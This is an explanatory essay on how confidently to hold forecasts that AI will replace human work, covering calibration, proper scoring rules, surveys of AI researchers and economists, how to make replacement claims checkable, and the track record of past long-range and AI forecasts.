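# How confidently to hold predictions that AI will replace humans

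## What it means to hold a forecast with confidence

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do the work people now do for pay range from the next few years to the next century, even though the forecasters often have much the same evidence. One well-read person gives even odds that it happens within five years, and another within forty. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board), two researchers from the same team compare how soon they expect the main milestones, and their estimates differ by factors of two or three. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that this lasting disagreement is itself evidence, and that informed people disagree too much for a narrow range of years to be reasonable.

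That is advice to be less confident. It is easy to misread because a forecaster can be "confident" in at least three senses, and can be very confident in one sense but hardly at all in another.

### High, narrow or firm

A person can be confident in a forecast in three ways. They can give it a high probability, such as a 95% chance that AI will do nearly all paid work by 2100, perhaps without knowing which decade it will happen in. They can give a narrow range of dates, such as 2036 to 2045. They can also hold their probability firmly, meaning that new evidence would change it little. Firmness is the hardest of the three to see because the stated number does not show it.

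If a coin has come up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. The chance is also 50% for a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed, because there is no reason to favour either side. Suppose each coin is then tossed ten more times and comes up heads eight times. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). The same ten tosses therefore raise the probability by 25 points for the bent coin, to 9/12 or 75%, but by less than a third of a point for the well-tested coin, to 509/1012 or 50.3%.

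In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of the 1921 book *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence (how much is for and how much against) from its amount, now usually called the weight of evidence. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes was unsure how much the idea mattered, and thought people could compare two weights only in a limited set of cases. In 2005 the philosopher James Joyce linked weight to "resilience", meaning that a probability based on a lot of evidence tends not to change much when a little more arrives. But a probability can also stay the same without any evidence behind it, because the person who holds it is stubborn.

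A forecast can also be firm when its range is wide. An atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has an even chance of decaying within about 12.3 years. A range with an 80% chance of containing the moment of decay would run from about 2 to 41 years from now. That range is very wide, but it is also firm, because further study of tritium would hardly shift it. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, use the standard terms for the two kinds of uncertainty involved. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the world, with odds that someone could know. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in the forecaster's own knowledge. The tritium range is wide because of aleatory uncertainty. A range of dates for AI replacing humans ought to be wide largely because of epistemic uncertainty, since nobody knows the odds, and for the same reason it ought to be fairly soft.

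Two people who both say "50% by 2040" may hold quite different views. One way to find out is to ask each what their forecast would be if a particular event happened next year.

### Ranges of dates, and when they are too narrow

A single predicted year shows none of this, but a forecast distribution, which spreads probability over possible dates, shows at least the first two kinds of confidence. The table gives two such distributions for the year in which AI becomes able to do nearly all paid work. The dates are illustrative, not estimates.

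| | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% likely by the end of | 2036 | 2030 |
| Mode (single most likely year) | 2039 | 2032 |
| Median (50% likely by then) | 2040 | 2040 |
| 90% likely by the end of | 2045 | 2075 |

The two forecasts have the same median, the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. But the 80% interval, which runs from the 10% date to the 90% date, spans nine years in the narrow forecast and forty-five in the broad one. The broad forecast's mode is eight years earlier than its median. This happens when a distribution has a long late tail, as distributions of arrival dates usually do, because the event cannot come earlier than today but can come very late. Someone who holds the broad forecast could honestly answer "when do you expect it?" with either 2032, the mode, or 2040, the median, and each answer would give a listener a different message.

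Widening a forecast around 2040 makes both near and distant dates more likely. Both columns come from a lognormal, a standard curve with a late tail, which gives about a 5% chance of arrival by the end of 2035 for the narrow forecast and about 34% for the broad one. Ord's own forecast is a real example of a broad one, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*.

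Whether a forecaster's range is too narrow depends on how accurate the forecaster is. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) compared how sure forecasters were with how often their favoured outcome happened, using 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events. On average the forecasters were 65.4% sure and right 63.3% of the time, which is very good. They did worse when they were most confident: forecasts made at 95% came true 90% of the time, and those made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time.

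Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Moore and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on half the days. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Yet most people are not even well calibrated. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts, says in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that when those experts were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% or 70% of the time.

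The most common error people make when giving ranges is overprecision, which means making the ranges too narrow for their real accuracy. Researchers typically ask people a question, such as how long the Nile is, and have them give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. Moore and Healy report in *Trouble with Overconfidence* that such ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

Soll and colleagues looked into why. One of their questions asked people to spread probability over the possible daily commuting times of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Across their three experiments, the spread people gave roughly matched the real spread in the population. But people did not know exactly where the real distribution lay, so they should have given a wider spread. They knew about this gap in their knowledge but not how to account for it. A forecaster of AI can make the same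 mistake by building a model of AI progress and reporting the spread of dates it produces, without widening it to allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

Professional forecasters are overconfident too, though how badly is less clear. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 economic forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey. The experts had 53% confidence in their accuracy but were right 23% of the time. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed analysed answers to the same survey from 1982 to 2022 and found milder overconfidence, which depended on how far ahead the forecasts looked. He divided the forecasters' squared errors by the variance of their stated distributions, so a ratio of one means that their stated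 uncertainty matched their errors. Less than a year ahead, the ratio was below one, so the forecasters were if anything too cautious. Between one and two years ahead, it was two to four, so typical errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters allowed for. The margins of error are wide, and for inflation they never exclude a ratio of one. The pattern is still a bad sign for longer forecasts, because these forecasters had experience and regular feedback, yet became overconfident when forecasting more than a year ahead.

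### Scoring a probability

Calibration can only be measured across many forecasts. To score a single forecast, forecasters mostly use the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, while one who gives it 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. Forecasting 90% instead of 60% therefore improves the score by 0.15 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.45 if it does not.

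The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, introduced the score to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from announcing whatever would score well instead of what they thought. (Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so the original scores are double the ones here.) It works for the following reason. Suppose a forecaster really believes that the chance is q and announces p. The score the forecaster should expect is

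q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster announces. The term before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so announcing a probability higher or lower than the one the forecaster believes makes the expected score worse. If the forecaster believes 60%, announcing 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, and announcing 90% gives 0.33. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a score with this property strictly proper.

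Some scoring rules that look sensible don't reward honest forecasts. Suppose the penalty were the distance between p and the outcome, rather than the square of that distance. A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely would then expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and 0.40 for announcing 100%, so the best strategy would be to claim certainty.

The argument is about averages, though, and luck can easily reverse the result on any single event. Suppose an honest forecaster says 60% and an overconfident one says 90% about events that have a 60% chance. On one question, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score 60% of the time, so anyone judging the two on a single prediction would probably pick the wrong one. The overconfident forecaster's chance of having the better total score falls to about 17% over ten independent questions of this kind, and to about 1% over fifty.

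### Where forecasters get their feedback

Forecasting became something like a discipline when people began to pose hundreds of questions and score the answers. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran the largest exercise, a set of tournaments from 2011 to 2015. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the work of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The team's thousands of volunteers put probabilities on more than 500 events, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by a given date. Public websites continue the practice. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, both of which are strictly proper.

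At the end of each year the team picked out the top 2% of its forecasters and called them superforecasters. They stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, year after year, whereas forecasters who had just been lucky should have slipped back towards the average the next year. Their mean Brier score was about half that of untrained volunteers working alone. The fine detail in their numbers also made their forecasts more accurate. When researchers rounded everyone's forecasts to a seven-step scale like the one intelligence analysts use, the superforecasters' mean scores got 6% to 10% worse, while the untrained volunteers' scores got only about half a percent worse.

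So some people are good at this, and others can get better. In Moore and colleagues' data, an hour of training cut the overconfidence of people working alone from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0. But the conditions were favourable. The questions had clear answers, generally within a year, and stayed open for 114 days on average. Forecasters saw their scores updated each time a question closed. Tetlock says in the *Fireside Chat* that the longest forecasts were 18 to 24 months in the IARPA work and five to ten years in the earlier studies of political experts.

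A forecast about 2050 has none of this. Someone who makes one at age 30 in 2026 learns the result at 54 and has time for perhaps one more try. Intermediate dates help little. The broad forecast in the table gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, and the narrow one gives almost none. If nothing has happened by then, the scores will be 0.01 and 0, which is next to no evidence about which forecaster is better calibrated. A superforecaster's record thus shows skill on questions that resolve within a year or two. That skill may carry over to questions about the middle of the century, but no personal record can confirm it, so any evidence has to come from other people's old predictions.

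Tetlock's own remedy is to look for nearer events that would be more likely if the distant one were going to happen. For example, if AI were going to displace large numbers of white-collar workers by 2040 or 2050, a forecaster might have expected a program to beat the world Go champion in 2016, which happened. Forecasters can be scored on questions like that within a few years. Subject-matter experts still have to estimate how much each such event should raise the probability of the distant one, and Tetlock concedes that the method depends on their being right.

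## Settling what "AI replacing humans" claims

The forecast "AI will replace humans by 2040" can't be scored, because people could still disagree in 2040 about whether it had come true. Suppose that by then AI can do an accountant's whole job and half of all firms use it for their accounts, but there are as many accountants as ever. Some people would say AI had replaced accountants, and others would say it hadn't because the number of accountants hadn't fallen. To make the forecast scorable, the forecaster has to say in advance what would count as replacement.

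### Capability, deployment and transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages. Capability comes when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have built that ability into widely used products and ways of working. Transformation of society begins when AI measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale.

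Each stage needs its own test. To test capability in bookkeeping, someone could give an AI system and some experienced bookkeepers the same records, from firms that none of them has seen, and have auditors check the results without knowing who produced which. The AI passes if its books contain no more errors than the bookkeepers' do. To test deployment, a representative survey could check whether AI keeps the books at most firms. To test transformation, official statistics could be used to check whether the hours of bookkeeping people do for pay have dropped by, say, half.

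The gaps between the stages can be long. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity across the sector didn't rise until two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might speed up its own adoption, so electricity is a weak guide to how long AI's gaps will be. But computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast economic effects, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major effect on jobs until 2045" could both be right.

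People also differ on how capable AI must be. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard and score AI on ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A stricter definition, common among people who build forecasting models, requires AI to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

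### A 69-year gap between tasks and jobs

The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some questions were about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

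Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet the pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL only by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. The gap between the 50% dates was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Between those two surveys, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164.

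For both questions, the survey told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", which contradicts Sarma and colleagues' statement that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Some respondents may have overlooked the instruction, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list as one possible explanation for the gap in a preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Another possible explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people think of physical work and "task" does not. That can hardly explain the whole gap, because the respondents expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years.

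The two questions also differed in their instructions and in the questions that came before them. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. (The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics.) Thinking about the jobs hardest to automate may have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which explanation is right.

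A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half said how likely it was within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the first group, the chance reached 50% after 17 years, or about 2040. For the second, it reached 50% after 34 years, or about 2057. The headline date of 2047 weights the two groups equally, and nobody knows which is more accurate. Forecasters can check for this effect by answering both ways and comparing the results.

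The published dates also depend on the analysis. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls. If someone gives a 20% chance within 50 years and says nothing about later dates, the shape of the curve determines when that person's forecast reaches 50%. Averaging also hides how much respondents disagree. A pooled 10% chance by 2027 could mean that everyone thought it 10% likely, or that a tenth of the respondents were certain of it and the rest ruled it out.

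The survey is still useful. Katja Grace, who leads it, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers and got answers from 15% of them. The team assigned different versions of the questions at random, so the gaps are unlikely to come from differences in who answered each version. It also keeps the questions almost identical from year to year, which makes changes over time more informative than the dates themselves. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years closer, and even the 34-year answer in 2023 was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, and the title of its report describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

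In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace also advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates, which give more reason to study the questions closely than to act on the exact numbers.

### What forecasters expect capable AI to do to jobs

A forecaster who has predicted when AI will reach a given capability still needs a separate forecast for jobs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) studied the two separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

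Every participant assigned probabilities to three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent. An ability counted only if AI could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

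On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, giving 45% to slow and 13% to rapid, while the public gave rapid progress 18%. All groups considered the rapid scenario the least likely of the three.

Participants then forecast the US economy twice, once overall and once assuming rapid progress. Their overall forecasts for 2030 were close to the present, with median growth of about 2.5% a year and 61% to 62% of adults in the labour force (working or looking for work), compared with 62.6% in January 2025. The table gives the median forecasts for mid-century, with the two groups of AI specialists combined.

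| | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | The same, if AI advances rapidly | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | The same, if AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists' overall forecast already includes a 14% chance of rapid progress. When they assume rapid progress is certain, their forecast for labour force participation falls by only 3.3 percentage points. Population ageing explains part of the forecast fall from today's level. To estimate AI's share, Karger and colleagues compare the economists' forecasts under rapid progress (55.0%) and slow progress (59.2%). The 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million people in an adult population of about 270 million.

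More surprisingly, even if AI advances rapidly, the median economist expects business and analytical jobs to make up about the same share of the labour force in 2050 as in 2025, when it was 20.4%. AI experts expect 18% and superforecasters 16%. All three groups were told to assume that AI outperforms every paralegal by 2030, and they still expect many office workers in 2050. In their written reasons for expecting only modest growth, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers.

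Karger and colleagues also examined why the experts disagreed about the long run. Some of the disagreement came from putting different odds on the three scenarios, but most came from expecting different economic effects in the same scenario. So two economists could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree widely about jobs in 2050.

These are opinions, and nobody has a track record of forecasting an economy like the one in the rapid scenario. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. The economists were also much less certain when they assumed rapid progress. Under that assumption, their pooled 80% interval for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 ran from about 45% to about 65%, a range that includes both near-normal and unprecedented levels. The study is good evidence that a forecast of AI capabilities is not enough to forecast the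 labour force, but much weaker evidence that the effect on jobs will be small.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do and forecasts of how many jobs it will replace can be only loosely connected. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2040. They think office employment has a 30% chance of halving by then if AI can do the work, and a 10% chance if it can't. Their overall chance that office employment halves is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 20%. If they become 90% sure that AI will be able to do the work, that chance rises only to 28%.

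### Two questions about white-collar work

"AI will replace white-collar workers", the example used from here on, is a typical loose claim. It contains at least two questions that people could settle.

> Question A: By what date will AI be able to do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as top human experts?

> Question B: When will the amount of paid cognitive work done by people in the United States fall to half its 2025 level?

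Question A is about capability and uses the strict definition, with the best professionals as the standard. To settle it, a panel could list cognitive occupations and collect real projects from each, including some that take months. AI systems and leading experts would do the same projects, and judges would compare the results without knowing who did which. The answer is "yes" once AI does at least as well as the experts in, say, 95% of the occupations. Choosing the percentage beforehand matters more than its exact value.

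Such a trial would be slow and expensive. A cheaper test is to consider what an employer would choose. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this test in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to define a "superhuman AI researcher". Roughly, AI reaches that level when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. The same test could work for lawyers or accountants, but companies never face that exact choice, so somebody has to judge what they would do. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to reach the superhuman researcher level in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. That is a bold forecast about capability in one occupation, and it doesn't predict how many people will have office jobs in 2030.

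The survey's date for HLMI does not answer Question A either, because HLMI includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Question A does neither, but it compares AI with top experts rather than with workers in general.

Question B looks easier, since governments already publish employment statistics, but it needs more decisions:

- Hours are a better measure than jobs. If every office worker went from forty hours a week to twenty, the amount of paid work would halve without anyone losing a job.
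- The count should be per person aged 25 to 54. Otherwise retirement and population growth would affect the answer.
- New occupations have to count if most of the work in them is cognitive. If AI wiped out today's office jobs and people moved into new ones, it would not have reduced the amount of paid cognitive work.
- The cause should be left out. A deep recession could also cut hours, but economists might argue for years about how much of a fall was due to AI. Requiring the fall to last three years would rule out most recessions.

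Given those choices, the answer to Question B is "yes" if average hours stay at or below half their 2025 level for three years in a row.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2050 are that 54.6% of adults will be in the labour force and that 16% of the labour force will be business and analytical workers. Multiplying these two separate medians gives a rough estimate that such workers will be about 9% of all adults, down from about 13% in 2025. So even their central forecast for rapid progress, a fall of roughly a third, is short of the halving in Question B, though business and analytical jobs are not all of cognitive work.

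Either event could come first. Suppose AI lets each office worker produce four times as much per hour. If customers want only twice as much, the hours needed fall by half, and Question B is settled even if AI is still well below top experts. If customers want four times as much, hours do not fall. AI could also meet the standard in Question A while laws, habits or a preference for dealing with people keep most office workers in their jobs.

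A question precise enough to check often covers less than what people care about. Sarma and colleagues give the forecasting site Metaculus as an example. In early 2026 its users' median date for AGI was about 2033, but the site's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI do. Quoting that date without the criteria makes it sound like a forecast of more advanced AI. Questions A and B have the same problem, so their dates should always appear with the wording of the question.

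### Signs that two people are answering different questions

People who argue about when AI will replace office workers may not disagree as much as they think. Some things to watch for:

- One person talks about what the newest models can do, while the other talks about employment figures.
- An impressive new model changes one person's date but not the other's, who would change it after a bad jobs report.
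- One says it is already happening and the other says it is decades away. They can both see what is happening now, so they probably differ about what counts.
- One is comparing AI with an average employee and the other with the best person in the field.
- One includes nurses and electricians, and the other means only work done at a computer.
- One forecast has a condition attached, such as "if nobody slows AI down", and the other allows for wars, regulation and everything else.
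- One gives a year and the other gives the probability of its happening by some year. The survey of AI researchers suggests that this alone can make a difference of 17 years.

The easiest way to find out is to ask both people for dates for Question A and Question B. If they agree on A and differ on B, they can discuss how employers and customers will respond instead of how capable the models are. Sometimes they will still disagree about A, because a shared definition removes only some of the disagreement about dates, as Sarma and colleagues note.

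## Checking how forecasts spanning decades have fared

Evidence on forecasts that reach as far as 2050 has to come from forecasts of similar length made decades ago. Few of those were precise enough to score, and the best set is about nuclear weapons and national borders rather than AI.

### Twenty-five-year forecasts of bombs and borders

Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away, as a sideline to his studies of political experts. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

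Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidate countries, including Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, such as a secession from Sudan or a shift in the border between Russia and Ukraine. They spent about a minute on each country. Four people in the 1988 group and eleven in the 1997 group specialized in nuclear weapons or their spread, and nine in the 1997 group specialized in secession and border disputes.

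The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. It includes two simple rules for comparison. The first is to predict that nothing will ever change. The second is to give every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the change happened. The second has an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known that share beforehand.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
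|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| "No change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| True share for every case | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "No change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| True share for every case | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the non-specialists at forecasting 10 and 25 years ahead. They gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years, compared with the non-specialists' 52%. They also had fewer false alarms. Events they rated more than 50% likely failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-specialists. The border specialists had no such advantage. They gave an average chance of only 37% to the border changes that happened within 25 years,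 slightly less than the non-specialists' 41%.

Accuracy fell about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues think this is most likely because scientists understand the engineering of a bomb much better than the politics that changes borders. If the trends continued past 25 years, the nuclear specialists would still do better after a century than someone who always says 50%, while the border forecasters would do no better than that after about 50 years. These projections extend far beyond the three data points they are based on, and always saying 50% is a weak standard for events that rarely happen.

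The nuclear result also rests on very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries on the list that became nuclear powers, so anyone who had worried about those three would look very skilled. The answer scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so a forecaster who saw a 3% risk had to answer either 0 or 10%. Of all the answers, 65% were 0.

Many of the forecasters also seem to have made an arithmetic mistake that is easy to repeat when forecasting AI. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay the same, should give it about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) within 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave lower later figures than this formula implies. They may have stuck too closely to their first number, though some may have expected the risk to fall. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

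### Why this was an easy test

Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They wanted rare changes, happening in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. On such topics, "no change" is a good forecast. It scores 0.12 for nuclear weapons over 25 years (lower is better), less than half the 0.25 that a forecaster gets for saying 50% every time. Forecasters then have to spot only the few exceptions, and in 1997 people who followed the news knew which countries had weapons programmes. Tetlock and colleagues themselves attribute the success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

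Forecasters of AI can't rely on assuming "no change", which has been a bad forecast of what AI can do over any recent five-year period. They also have no base rate to use, because there are no earlier cases of machines overtaking experts at all cognitive work. Forecasts of nuclear proliferation and border changes had both advantages, and their errors were still roughly two and a half times as large at 25 years as at five. Forecasts about AI would probably not hold up better.

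Question A, about what AI can do, is perhaps a little more like the nuclear questions, because its causes are technical and some are measurable. But the steps to a bomb were known in 1997, and nobody has a list of the steps that remain for AI. Question B, about paid work, depends on what employers, customers and governments do, so it looks more like the border questions, on which specialist knowledge didn't help.

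The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The nuclear specialists said 11% on average and the non-specialists 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse than the non-specialists, at 0.85 against 0.73. A good record from quiet decades comes partly from expecting little to happen, and an abrupt change would most hurt the scores of people who expected that.

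### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser searched on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for large, varied collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few studies that had scored many old forecasts, and commissioned another with a target of at least 400. All of them had such serious problems that his main finding was that it is hard to learn anything from them.

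Some old forecasts are easy to check, such as one from 1977 that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 gave no standard of reliability. Another from that year predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a program that does well only on IQ tests would count. Even a forecast with an exact number can be impossible to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The researchers found two sources of figures, but neither covered 2000 itself, and people disagree on what counts as one city.

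Hardly any of the forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There is also usually no simple baseline, such as extending a trend line, to compare the forecasts with. Without one, nobody can tell whether a forecaster with many correct predictions was skilful or had picked easy questions.

Scoring can also introduce mistakes. The commissioned study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecast from 1978 was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the scorers marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985.

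Few long-range forecasts have been properly scored, so people defend or dismiss long-range forecasting by recalling famous hits or flops. They also exaggerate the research. People often say that experts do no better than chance beyond five years, and Tetlock himself once wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser rechecked Tetlock's 2005 figures and found a smaller drop than he had expected. By Tetlock's own conversion, the experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on forecasts of a year or two and about 16 on longer ones, mostly of three to five years. The experts predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes on the shorter forecasts and about 13% on the longer ones. So their forecasts weren't very good at either one year or five.

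Holden Karnofsky later commissioned the firm Arb Research to score nonfiction predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb gave two points for a prediction that was clearly right, one for a near miss or an ambiguous case, and none for a clear failure. In *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, Karnofsky (2022) concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Others who have scored futurists think the record is much worse. The scores depend a lot on the judge. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, had a language model score one of Asimov's articles by roughly the same rules, and the model agreed with Arb on seven of the ten predictions both had picked out. Scores like these can't measure calibration, because they leave out how sure the writers were.

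### What early AI researchers predicted

In the most famous failed forecast about AI, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* dates it to 1960. Either way, the twenty years had passed by 1985, and machines were nowhere near that capable.

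People leave out the rest of the passage, where Simon separates capability from jobs, much as Questions A and B do. He expected that machines would be able to do any work, but that people would keep the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest, such as physical work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. Simon's claim about capability was still very sweeping, and it was wrong, but he did not predict that work would disappear by 1985.

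In 1957 Simon had also said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, but in 1997, forty years after the prediction rather than ten.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave ranges, which make the overprecision that Moore and Healy describe easier to see. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he put an explosion of machine-driven science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. That range was still only twenty years wide, and it too ended without such a machine.

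Others in the field were less hopeful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50, which meant after 2022. These forecasts are rarely quoted. One of the most quoted predictions may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least one clear factual error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

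### A database of predictions, and an error in it

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tried to replace such anecdotes with data. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the prediction was a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. There was some support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since 21 of 62 expert predictions put it 16 to 25 years in the future. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life, which gave little support to the popular theory that people predict AI will come just in time to save them from death. The finding that attracted the most attention was that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts,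 which suggested that expertise didn't help in predicting when AI would arrive.

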